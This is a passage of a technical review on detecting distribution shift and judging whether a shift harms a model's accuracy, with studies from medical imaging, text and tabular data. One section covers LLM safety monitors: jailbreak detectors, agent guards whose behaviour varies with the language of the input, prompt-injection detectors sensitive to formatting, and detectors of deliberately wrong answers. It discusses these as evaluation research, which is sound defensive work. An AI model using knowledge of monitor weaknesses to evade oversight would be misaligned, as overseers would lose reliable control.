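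Kore and colleagues give a good reason to investigate alarms even when measured performance is stable. Hospitals often check a model on a small labelled sample with a fixed mix of patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month. The expected error rate is 9.2%. If women come to make up 90% of the patients, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives about 9.2%. With an alarm on the inputs, the hospital would know to change its sample.

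### Retinal photographs and the choice of performance measure

A shift can also improve one measure of performance while worsening another. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a network on part of a collection of 130,486 retinal photographs to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. They measured its performance in subgroups, and they simulated hospitals that see mainly one subgroup.

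| Test photographs | Accuracy, five grades | Accuracy, needs referral or not | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 94% | 66% | 98% |
| Women | 88% | 94% | 66% | 98% |
| Men | 85% | 93% | 66% | 98% |
| Latin American patients | 87% | 94% | 66% | 98% |
| White patients | 90% | 95% | 54% | 99% |
| Patients with other illnesses | 84% | 90% | 82% | 96% |

*Results from Koch and colleagues. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing referral whom the network identifies, and specificity the share of the others whom it clears.*

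At a hospital with only White patients, the network's accuracy would rise slightly, but it would miss 46% of the patients who need referral instead of 34%. With a tolerance of ten percentage points, this shift counts as harmful if performance is measured by sensitivity, but not if it is measured by accuracy. Among patients with other illnesses, accuracy is lower and sensitivity is higher.

Koch and colleagues compared a domain classifier like that of Rabanser and colleagues with a learned kernel and with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the grading network's outputs. With 500 photographs per test, the domain classifier detected a shift to White patients every time after learning from 100 examples. It needed about 2,000 examples for nearly perfect detection of a shift to Latin American patients, who make up 70% of the collection. The grading network's results for Latin American patients match its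 overall results, so missing that shift would have done little harm.

A change in the share of women and men was by far the hardest shift to detect. People cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Only the domain classifier found the change, in 79% of tests after training on 30,000 photographs. Even a complete change to one sex would alter accuracy by at most two points, so a team would not need to keep collecting data until its detector found this shift.

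Resolution is part of the representation too. When Koch and colleagues shrank the photographs from 512 to 96 pixels a side, the domain classifier's detection rate for a shift in image quality fell from 81% to 45% with 100 test photographs. Shrinking the photographs probably removed some of the fine detail that reveals poor quality.

### A tumour model at two new hospitals

Guan and Zhou (2026) separate shift from harm most clearly, in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They studied PathGen-CLIP, which classifies tissue by comparing an image with short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. The reference set contained 33,560 images from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Two further hospitals, each with a different scanner, supplied 34,904 and 85,054 images. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 from each, always half tumour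 and half normal.

| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum mean discrepancy, relative to baseline | about 25 times | about 25 times |
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to baseline | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in the tumour model's AUROC | about −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

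*The same model and detectors at two new hospitals, from Guan and Zhou.*

All the detectors found a large shift at both hospitals, but the shift was harmful at only one. The Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at the other hospital, where the model improved slightly, so no threshold on that distance could flag the harmful shift without also flagging the harmless one.

The multiples overstate the differences because Guan and Zhou computed the baseline by comparing batches from the reference set with the whole set, which contained those same images. *HistoFID* used separate halves, which gives a fairer estimate of ordinary variation. However, changing the baseline would rescale both hospitals' multiples equally, so their order would stay the same.

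Their alternative uses the model's confidence. If p_i is the predicted probability of tumour for image i, they compute

C = (2/n) Σ_i |p_i − 0.5|

which is 0 if the model is undecided about every image and 1 if it is certain about all of them. This average fell at the hospital where performance dropped and rose at the other. But the 20 batches from one hospital share its scanner and its stains, so the evidence that confidence follows performance rests on two cases. Confidence can also mislead, as it did in the skin and ultrasound images where a ruler or annotation made the classifier more certain.

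### Changes that the classifier ignores

Features can change without affecting performance because, as with the ImageNet classifiers, many changes to the features leave every logit unchanged. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes trigger alarms, using two public chest X-ray classifiers with 1,024 features and logits for five findings.

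In six tests, they moved the features only in directions that do not affect these logits. A detector that used 64 principal components of the features raised an alarm in all six, and one that used the logits raised none. The result also held when they moved the features only in directions that preserve every output of the released models, not just these five.

Real changes to an image rarely leave the outputs unchanged, so the researchers also altered X-rays in 30 ways, including changes in brightness, noise, blur and rotation. They compared 200 reference images with 200 altered ones. The feature detector raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit detector in 52%.

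They then tested which signal best predicted the damage, measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. The change in the average output probabilities predicted it best, and neither of the two feature signals did better than guessing the average damage seen in other alterations. For the loss of AUROC, however, the maximum mean discrepancy on features was the best predictor.

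Before the experiment, Badea and colleagues set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75, and neither classifier reached it on these X-rays. The exact tests do not depend on the classifier's quality, but the results about damage may differ for a model good enough to use in a hospital.

### The same scan at different spacings

Comparisons between hospitals cannot hold the patient constant, but resampling a scan can. A CT scan is a stack of slices, and hospitals choose different distances between them. Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026), in *REFORM-3D*, took scans with a spacing of 1 millimetre in every direction and resampled them to 3 or 5 millimetres between slices. The anatomy is the same, although thin structures may become harder to see. They measured how far the features moved by

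drift = 1 − cos(z, z′)

where z and z′ are the features of the same scan at two spacings. They also trained a simple classifier on features at one spacing and tested it at another, to find out whether the features still carried the same medical information.

| Encoder | Drift × 100 | Accuracy at another spacing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMind | 0.1 | 57.1% |
| VoCo | 0.8 | 74.6% |
| 3DINO, averaged features | 3.6 | 77.8% |
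| 3DINO, summary token | 16.3 | 75.1% |
| Med3DINO-SA, averaged features | 5.4 | 79.7% |
| Med3DINO-SA, summary token | 18.4 | 81.0% |

*Results on abdominal CT scans from Assefa and colleagues. The summary token is a list of features that the network computes for the whole scan.*

For the same scans and the same change, the measured drift varies by a factor of more than 180. Within 3DINO alone, it varies more than fourfold depending on whether a team uses the summary token or averages the features from all parts of the scan. To interpret a drift figure, readers therefore need to know both the encoder and which of these methods was used.

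The encoder with the lowest drift also has the lowest accuracy. Features may be stable because they ignore slice spacing, or because they hardly distinguish anything. Assefa and colleagues illustrate the second possibility by comparing features of different organs. With VoCo, an organ had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to itself at another spacing and about 0.86 to other organs. With Med3DINO-SA, the figures were 0.96 and 0.37.

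These similarities allow a correction much like dividing by a floor. When the spacing changed, VoCo's features moved by 0.01, about 7% of their average distance of 0.14 from the features of other organs. Med3DINO-SA's features moved by 0.04, about 6% of their average distance of 0.63. The values are rounded, so the two percentages are indistinguishable, and most of VoCo's apparent stability disappears after the correction.

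Assefa and colleagues also trained three versions of Med3DINO on the same 62,638 scans, changing only how training handled spacing. One version defined its training crops in numbers of voxels, the small blocks that make up a scan, and another took account of the physical distance between slices. On the abdominal scans, the voxel-based version's summary token drifted less (10.9 against 18.4), but the spacing-aware version's kept more medical information (81.0% against 77.2%). Real scanners also differ in noise, dose and reconstruction, which resampling does not imitate, so when a hospital replaces a scanner, a team would still need scans from both machines to know how far its features move.

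## Text: changes of style against changes of meaning

Features such as genre, register, length and formatting are to a text what the background is to a photograph. A complaint written in capitals or in another language is still a complaint. As with images, which features count as background depends on the task. The subject of a review is background for a model that judges whether the review is favourable, but a model that sorts texts by topic has to identify it.

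*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides a text's representation into semantic features φ_s, which depend on the label, and background features φ_b, which do not. A background shift mainly changes φ_b, for example, when a model trained on film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift mainly changes φ_s, for example, when a user asks a flight-booking assistant for meal vouchers.

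### Perplexity and confidence

Arora and colleagues compared two detectors. One uses GPT-2, a language model that they trained further on the reference texts. For a text of T tokens (words or pieces of words), its score is the perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) )

A high score indicates an unusual text. The score averages over tokens because the total probability of a text falls as the text gets longer, so a detector that used the total would react strongly to length. The other detector is the MSP of RoBERTa, a classifier trained on the same texts.

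If φ_s and φ_b are independent, the two detectors rest on different quantities:

log p(x) = log p(φ_s) + log p(φ_b)

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_s | y) p(y)

The background contributes to the likelihood but cancels out of the class probabilities. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with artificial texts made of 200 normally distributed numbers. If 40 are semantic and 160 are background, moving every background number by half a standard deviation adds 40 to a text's squared distance from its class centre. Before the shift, that distance averages about 200, with a standard deviation of 20. The exact density therefore detects the shift with an AUROC of about 90. The best classifier gives the background numbers zero weight, so the AUROC of its confidence stays at 50, which is chance level.

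They then tested 14 pairs of real datasets. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In SNLI, MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For the two semantic shifts, they trained on some classes of a dataset and used texts from the other classes as the new texts.

| Reference texts | New texts | Perplexity | MSP | Change in accuracy |
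|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 96.9 | 82.6 | −6.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 86.6 | 61.8 | −5.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| RTE | MNLI | 81.4 | 55.5 | +2.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 75.7 | 56.1 | −4.4 |
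| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |
| 5 news categories | 36 other categories | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| 4 encyclopedia classes | 10 other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |

*AUROC in percent from Arora and colleagues, with the change in the classifier's accuracy in percentage points. The last two rows are semantic shifts.*

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background shifts, with an average AUROC of 87.9 against 67.4 for MSP. MSP did better on both semantic shifts, averaging 83.9 against 67.8, but two pairs are weak evidence. Both networks date from 2019 and have about 110 million parameters, so the exact figures are of historical interest. With a larger RoBERTa, MSP nearly matched perplexity on the shift from IMDB to Yelp. Arora and colleagues suspect that the larger network had learned some background features.

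For a team that worries about errors, the last column matters more than the average AUROC. If the team tolerates an accuracy loss of up to ten percentage points, only the two shifts away from SNLI are harmful. Perplexity separates Yelp reviews from SST-2 more clearly (98.7) than RTE from SNLI (94.6), but the classifier improves slightly on Yelp and loses 22.6 points on RTE. Across the 12 background shifts, the rank correlation between AUROC and lost accuracy is 0.83 for MSP and 0.20 for perplexity. These shifts are not independent because they share datasets and classifiers, but MSP was also the best indicator of errors on ImageNet.

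Arora and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated classifier is confident when it is right, so its confidence hardly changes on new texts that it handles well. They suggest that adapting the model to the new kind of text may be more useful than detecting a shift that is mostly background.

Perplexity also fails on some obvious changes. Adding the phrase "and true is true" five times to the first sentence of each MNLI pair lowered perplexity's AUROC to 19.6. Repeated words are easy to predict, so they raise the likelihood, much as plain backgrounds do in photographs. A simple classifier that counts words, trained on examples of the change, reached an AUROC of 100.

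### Clusters of text embeddings

Commercial monitors often use an embedding, a list of numbers that an encoder computes for a whole text. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared six kinds of embedding for monitoring. Four of the five researchers worked for Fiddler AI, which sells a monitoring platform that uses the paper's method.

The method first divides the embeddings of the reference texts into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that each text lies close to one of them. It records the share of texts in each cluster as a histogram F. It then assigns every new text to the nearest of the same centres, which gives a second histogram G. The drift value is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

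JSD(F, G) = ½ KL(F‖M) + ½ KL(G‖M), where M = ½(F + G)

Suppose five clusters correspond to five topics, each with 20% of the texts. If one topic grows to 60% and the others shrink to 10% each, the divergence is about 0.086 with natural logarithms. If all the texts become more formal but each stays in its cluster, the divergence is zero. The method can miss a new topic if its texts spread over the old clusters in the usual proportions.

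Gupta and colleagues changed the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and the mix of demographic groups mentioned in online comments. They also compared food reviews from 2006 and 2007 with those from later years. They judged each embedding by how strongly its drift value responded to these changes, using ten clusters and 300 numbers per text.

Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embeddings, Ada-001 and Ada-002, did well, and none was consistently the best. Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, did poorly throughout. TF-IDF, which weights words by their rarity, and BERT did well in some tests and badly in others. The gain from adding clusters levelled off at between 6 and 10 clusters, and the gain from longer embeddings levelled off at about 256 dimensions.

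These drift values are on a common scale across encoders, unlike raw Fréchet distances. With any encoder, chance produces a divergence of about (k − 1)/(8n) for k clusters, a batch of n texts and a much larger reference set. For ten clusters and 600 comments, that is about 0.002. A higher drift value therefore indicates that the clusters separate the changed groups better.

Whether that is an advantage depends on how the change affects the model, which the comparison did not measure. In the newsgroup posts, topic is also the label. If a classifier is equally accurate on every topic, a change in the mix of topics would not affect its overall accuracy, and the most sensitive embedding would only produce the strongest unnecessary alarm. Sensitivity is easier to justify for the comments. Arora and colleagues cite a classifier of toxic comments, trained on a version of the same collection, whose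 accuracy was 34.2% lower for the worst-served demographic group than on average. If comments about that group became more common, the classifier's overall error rate would rise.

The tests also did not vary style while holding topic constant. An encoder that groups texts neatly by topic may respond less to a change of register.

A drift alarm can help uncover a change in data processing, as it did for one of Fiddler's customers, an online design platform. The platform's search queries were monitored for two and a half months, with 1.3 million new queries compared against 500,000 reference queries. The daily drift value rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of the rise came from one cluster, which contained gibberish and queries in languages other than English, and the cause was a change in how the platform processed such queries. Gupta and colleagues do not report whether the search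 results got worse. They learned that customers wanted an explanation along with the drift value, so they added typical examples and distinctive words for each cluster.

### The deployed classifier's own embeddings

*DriftLens* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) uses embeddings from the deployed classifier instead of a separate encoder. It computes the Fréchet distance between a reference set and each new window of texts or images, once for the whole window and once for each predicted label. It sets each threshold to the largest distance measured across many windows drawn from data without drift.

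In one example, a classifier trained only on world news, business and sport received articles about science and technology. The distance rose most for texts labelled as world news and hardly at all for those labelled as sport, so an engineer can see which labels the new articles were given. All the tool's built-in tests simulate drift with texts from a class absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier cannot label such texts correctly, so none of these shifts is harmless, and the tests do not show how the tool responds to a change of style.

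### Harmless prompts and safety monitors

The inputs to large language models vary widely even when nothing is wrong. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* measured how this affects a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a safety classifier's scores for prompts. The false-alarm rate was 4.3% on the original harmless prompts and 23.4% on a mixture from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. Setting the threshold on the mixture lowered the 23.4% rate to 2.6%.

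Creative writing caused most of the extra alarms. But before the test, the researcher had removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative ones. If those prompts were really harmless, the classifier misjudged them, and increasing creative writing's share from 10% to 30% would raise the classifier's error rate by up to 12 percentage points. That would be a harmful shift, and an alarm would be justified. The experiment used only one classifier, and the preprint lists 19 corrections to its previous version.

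*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in detectors that look inside a language model for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. One of them, MTK, compares a prompt's activations in each layer with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. It then flags prompts with an unusual pattern using an isolation forest, an algorithm that finds points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

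The researchers set each threshold to allow 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear classifier on activations | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe (gradients) | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
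| HiddenDetect (hidden states) | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| MTK, threshold from ToxicChat | 5.4% | 3.2% | 4.8% | 4.2% |

*False-alarm rates on harmless ToxicChat prompts for four language models, from Tehabsim and colleagues. All thresholds except those in the last row come from Dolly.*

A threshold set from only 200 Dolly prompts is imprecise, and chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the rates are higher. The rates for MTK and the linear classifier are high partly because their harmless examples include other Dolly prompts, so they give Dolly unusually low scores. The last row shows that setting the threshold from real users' prompts largely solves the problem for MTK, although a higher threshold also lets more attacks through.

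ToxicChat differs from Dolly in subject as well as style, so these figures do not isolate the effect of either. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) comes closer to doing so by translating the same material. It tested guards, which are models that approve or block an AI agent's steps. For Nemotron 3.5 30B-A3B, translation raised the share of harmless steps blocked by 4.7 percentage points in German, 4.1 in Turkish and 5.0 in Amharic. Some smaller guards blocked more harmless steps in some languages and fewer in others. For example, the share blocked by Nemotron 3 Nano 4B fell by 2.2 points in French and rose by 2.5 in Swahili.

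*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested formatting by applying three changes of surface form to 333 harmless texts and 333 prompt injections, which are texts that smuggle instructions into a model's input. The changes mainly made the detectors raise more false alarms. The harmless texts already contained security-related language, however, so ordinary messages might cause fewer. Like the guards, these detectors learned from labelled examples of what to block, so the results do not carry over directly to anomaly detectors, which learn only what is normal.

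Anomaly detectors on a language model's activations often use the same scores as image detectors. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) computes the Mahalanobis distance of each layer's activations from those of trusted examples. It also computes the local outlier factor, which compares how densely points lie around an input and around its neighbours. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fitted a Mahalanobis detector to easy questions that a model answered honestly, then measured how well the detector separated honest from deliberately wrong behaviour on hard questions.

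Both test sets were harder than the reference set, so the AUROC does not show how the detector responds to difficulty alone. With a threshold set on easy questions, the detector could flag every honest answer just because the questions were hard, and the AUROC could still be high. None of these studies measures the false-alarm rate of an activation-based anomaly detector on harmless prompts that have been reworded, translated or reformatted.

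## Harmless shifts in tabular data, and how monitors decide whether to act

Tables of hospital admissions or loan applications have no background or style, but they also change in ways that barely affect a model's accuracy. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) measured how often detectors flag such changes. Their co-author Stephan Rabanser led the 2019 comparison on digits and small photographs.

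The monitored models, TabPFN and TabICL, are prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given a table with known answers and some new rows, the network predicts the missing answers in a single pass, without further training. The detectors use either its output probabilities or the features just before its last layers.

### Different rows, similar accuracy

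| Data | Reference rows | New rows | Change in accuracy | Nearest neighbour | MMD | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | Emergency admissions | Elective admissions | +2.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.869 |
| Bank marketing | Calls in May–August 2008 | Calls in October–November 2008 | −4.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Credit default | Clients with a university education | Clients who went to graduate school | −2.8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.764 |
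| US incomes | One state | Another state | −3.1 | 0.926 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.833 |

*AUROC for telling batches of new rows from batches of reference rows, from Nguyen and colleagues, with the change in TabPFN's accuracy in percentage points.*

The three detectors that use features separate old from new almost perfectly on all four datasets. Nguyen and colleagues write that every standard detector reaches 0.9, but in their own figures MSP is below 0.9 on three datasets and the energy score is below it on one.

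Elective patients do differ from emergency patients in nearly every column, and in the bank data, the columns for interest rates and consumer confidence moved abruptly after Lehman Brothers collapsed between the two periods of calls. But the model's accuracy fell by less than five points on three of the datasets and rose on the diabetes data.

Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.84 points. They derived this limit from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that with N rows from each distribution, chance alone produces a drop larger than √(ln 20 / N) at most 5% of the time. They had 1,280 rows. The limit is therefore the smallest drop they could distinguish from noise, and it doesn't depend on how large a drop an operator could accept. With four times as many rows, the limit would be 2.42 points, and the bank, credit and income shifts would all count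 as harmful although the models had not changed.

### A test aimed at harm

Nguyen and colleagues designed their own test, CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), to react to harm. It keeps back some labelled reference rows, called the anchor set. For each new batch of 128 rows, it records the model's predictions and then trains the model's last layers for 50 steps on two goals at once:

L = L_anchor + L_disagree

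The first term is low when the model gives the right answers for the anchor rows, and the second is low when it contradicts the predictions it has just made for the batch. On familiar rows the model is usually confident and right, so learning to contradict itself makes its answers on the anchor rows worse. On unfamiliar rows the two goals interfere less, so the anchor loss is lower. CALD runs the same procedure on 50 batches of reference rows and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the reference losses.

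If nothing has shifted and the team fixes all settings in advance, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the main results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate for those using data they knew to be shifted.

They tested CALD and 15 other detectors on 14 datasets, including images and texts that an encoder had turned into table rows. By their limit, seven of the shifts count as harmful and seven as harmless.

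| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| MSP | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65% | 39% |
| MMD on features | 94% | 83% |
| Nearest neighbour | 86% | 86% |

*Averages over seven datasets each, calculated from the rates that Nguyen and colleagues report. GradOrth measures how much of a row's features lies along the main directions of the reference features. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the overall average.*

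On these datasets, the nearest-neighbour score raises alarms equally often on harmful and harmless shifts, so its alarms don't indicate whether a shift is harmful. CALD with TabICL has the best combination of the two alarm rates, but its lead over MSP is modest, and MSP needs no extra training. With either model, CALD raised an alarm for at least 98% of the batches on the bank data and at least 92% on the diabetes data.

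Some of CALD's correct silence also looks accidental. In five of its 14 results on harmless shifts, it raised no alarm for at least 92% of batches. In four of those five, the anchor loss was usually higher on new rows than on reference rows, and CALD tests only for a lower loss. In the same four cases, the rule for choosing the learning rate found no stable value and fell back to 0.0001. The clearest example is the census data, with men as the reference and women as the new rows. The anchor loss separated the two groups perfectly, but it was higher for women, which the test ignores. The higher loss might be a sign of better accuracy, which rose by about nine points, but accuracy also improved on the diabetes data, where the loss fell and CALD raised an alarm.

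### Which part of a shift raises the error

Nguyen and colleagues explain the unwanted alarms with an exact formula for the loss of accuracy. Let p₀ be the reference distribution and p₁ the new one, both over pairs of an input and its answer. Let r(x, y) = p₁(x, y)/p₀(x, y), and let ℓ(x, y) be 1 if the model is wrong about the pair and 0 if it is right. Then

loss of accuracy = E_p₀[ (r − 1) · ℓ ]

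Pairs that the model gets right have ℓ = 0, so they add nothing to the error. The model's accuracy changes only when the pairs it gets wrong appear more or less often, while a feature detector reacts to changes anywhere in the feature distribution.

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into three groups, and the model's error rate within each group stays the same.

| | Group A (5% errors) | Group B (5% errors) | Group C (50% errors) | Overall error |
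|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 10% | 9.5% |
| New applicants, case 1 | 5% | 85% | 10% | 9.5% |
| New applicants, case 2 | 25% | 20% | 55% | 29.8% |

*Invented shares of each group among the applicants.*

The total variation distance from the reference is 0.45 in both cases. A detector that measures only this distance cannot distinguish the two shifts, although the first is harmless and the second triples the error rate.

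CALD is more selective than a distance measure, but its anchor loss also depends on the features of rows the model classifies correctly. With TabPFN on the diabetes data, the gradient of the disagreement goal was weaker for elective patients and pointed slightly less directly against the anchor goal. Over 50 steps, this lowered the final anchor loss from about 0.75 to about 0.4. The average gap was 0.352 on the diabetes data, where accuracy rose, and 0.069 on tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

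In a test on synthetic data, CALD ignored a harmless input shift of 0.7 standard deviations but flagged shifts of 2.1 and 7.1. Its theory guarantees a lower anchor loss only for inputs very far from the reference data. Nguyen and colleagues checked this condition on ten datasets, and none met it.

### Why the inputs alone cannot settle harm

The formula contains the answer y, which a monitor without labels never sees. If f(x) is the model's prediction and Q the new distribution, the error rate on new data is

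E_Q[ P_Q( y ≠ f(x) | x ) ]

We can determine from the inputs which x occur and what the model predicts for them, but not the probability inside the brackets. For the same batch of loan applications, the predictions could all be right or all be wrong. Changing φ doesn't help, because every representation of x is computed from x.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrates this with 1.37 million loans issued over 11 years. Four monitors tracked the distribution of the model's scores, the input columns, the entropy of the predictions and the distribution of confidence. When Solozobov changed only the relation between inputs and answers, the monitors' readings did not change at all in any time window. None of the monitors uses answers, so this result follows from the design and illustrates the argument without adding evidence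 for it.

Lenders face this problem in practice because they may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a borrower repays. During that time, a recession could make previously safe borrowers default even though their applications look the same as before.

### Replacing "different" by "worse"

Without labels, a test for harm needs a substitute for the missing answers. D-SOS, a test by Vathy Kamulete, uses outlier scores, which can include a measure of the model's uncertainty. It checks whether the new data are worse than the reference data, not just different. Suppose 5% of reference rows and 1% of new rows have a very high outlier score. With enough data, a two-sample test detects the difference, but D-SOS should not raise an alarm because unusual rows have become rarer.

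As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, Detectron (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) trains a small group of additional classifiers to disagree with the deployed model on the new batch while still agreeing with it on data like the training set. Detectron raises an alarm if these classifiers disagree with the model much more often than they would on a batch of reference data.

The idea is that the training data may not determine the right answer for every input. Suppose all training applicants earn between 20,000 and 60,000 dollars a year. A rule that approves everyone above 40,000 and a rule that approves only those between 40,000 and 100,000 give the same answers for all of these applicants. The rules disagree about applicants who earn 200,000, and the training data cannot show which rule is right. Detectron needs to train further copies of the deployed model, which takes too much compute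 when the model is a PFN, so CALD adapts the idea to PFNs.

According to Solozobov's summary, Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train an error estimator and use its output in place of the true error, so that they can test for a harmful shift as inputs arrive. For the lender's three groups, a perfect estimator would have learned error rates of 5%, 5% and 50%. Its average estimate would be 9.5% in the first case and 29.8% in the second, which would distinguish the two shifts even though they have the same distance. But if the error rate in group A rose to 30% while the groups kept their original shares, the true overall error would be 22% and the estimate would still be 9.5%.

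| Method | Stand-in for the answers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Predicted probabilities | The probabilities remain accurate on new data |
| D-SOS | Outlier scores | Higher scores go with more errors |
| Detectron | Disagreement between classifiers | The model errs where the training data leave the answer open |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Estimated errors | The error rate for a given input has not changed |
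| CALD | Loss on the anchor rows | Harmful shifts lower this loss and harmless ones do not |

*The assumption that each method needs in order to detect harm without labels.*

Combining two stand-ins can reduce unwanted alarms. Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal for CALD, the fall in confidence:

μ = (average probability of the right answer on the anchor set) − (average MSP on the new batch)

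If the model's probabilities are accurate on both sets, μ is close to the loss of accuracy. The combined detector raises an alarm only if CALD does and μ exceeds a threshold, so it can only remove alarms. TabPFN's predictions were slightly more certain for elective patients than for emergency patients, so the threshold on μ would probably remove the alarm on the diabetes data. It would also remove a justified alarm if the model became confidently wrong.

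### Betting against an unchanged model

Prinster and colleagues (2025) use weighted conformal test martingales. Solozobov reports that these adapt to mild shifts in the inputs, detect harmful shifts quickly, and identify whether a harmful shift is a change in the relation between inputs and answers or an extreme shift in the inputs. Distinguishing the two requires the answers, because the relation can't be determined from the inputs alone.

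A conformal test ranks each new case among the reference cases, for instance by the size of the model's error. The p-value is the share of cases with an error at least as large, and if nothing has changed it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The martingale is like a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that small p-values will be common. One fair bet multiplies the money by

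g(p) = 0.5 / √p

which averages 1 if nothing has changed. A p-value of 0.5 reduces the money to 71% of what it was, and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row turn 1 dollar into 25. Without a change, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the gambler plays. A team can therefore check the total after every case and still keep its overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

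The weights correct for expected changes in the inputs. If the share of patients over 70 rises from 30% to 60%, each older reference patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger one gets a weight of 4/7. The weighted reference group then has the same age mix as the new patients, so the change in age alone no longer produces small p-values.

Such weighting can hide a harmful shift. Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 40% of older ones. A shift toward older patients raises its overall error rate from 15.5% to 26%, which counts as harmful if the tolerance is ten points. The weighted test does not raise an alarm because the model does as well as expected in each age group. A team that uses such weights therefore also needs to track the average error.

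### Allowing a set amount of difference

A test can also keep comparing distributions but allow a stated distance between them, whereas ordinary two-sample tests allow none. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that these ordinary tests react to any difference their statistic registers, including harmless ones. Its test looks for adversarial images by comparing how widely the features spread and how they respond to small random noise. With only 10 images, it almost always detects attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255. A test this sensitive would also need very few images to flag a harmless change that affects the same properties.

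The alternative is to change the null hypothesis from "no difference" to "a difference of at most ε", the principle behind *Learning to Test*. In the earlier colour example, with n inputs per sample and a mean that had moved by δ standard deviations, the test statistic was on average δ√(n/2). A tolerance of ε standard deviations reduces it to

(δ − ε) √(n/2)

With a shift of δ = 0.1, a tolerance of ε = 0.2 and 10,000 inputs per sample, the ordinary test gives a statistic of about 7.1, far above its threshold of 1.96, while the test with a tolerance gives about −7.1. More data makes the second test even less likely to raise an alarm for this shift. If the mean moves by 0.3, both tests raise an alarm at this sample size, but the test with a tolerance needs about 540 inputs per sample to have a 50% chance of raising one.

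Choosing ε is harder. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected using the original procedure for CIFAR-10, so a team might reasonably choose a tolerance that accepts it. Nguyen and colleagues report that classifiers usually lose 6 to 10 points of accuracy on it, but TabPFN, working on features from a ResNet-18, lost 12.4. If the team tolerates a loss of up to ten points, the shift is harmless for most classifiers but harmful for TabPFN. No single tolerance on the distance between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 can therefore suit every classifier.

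### Thirty days without a shift

A deployed monitor runs every day, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. In an ICLR workshop paper, *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on 14-column census records. Each daily batch came from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false.

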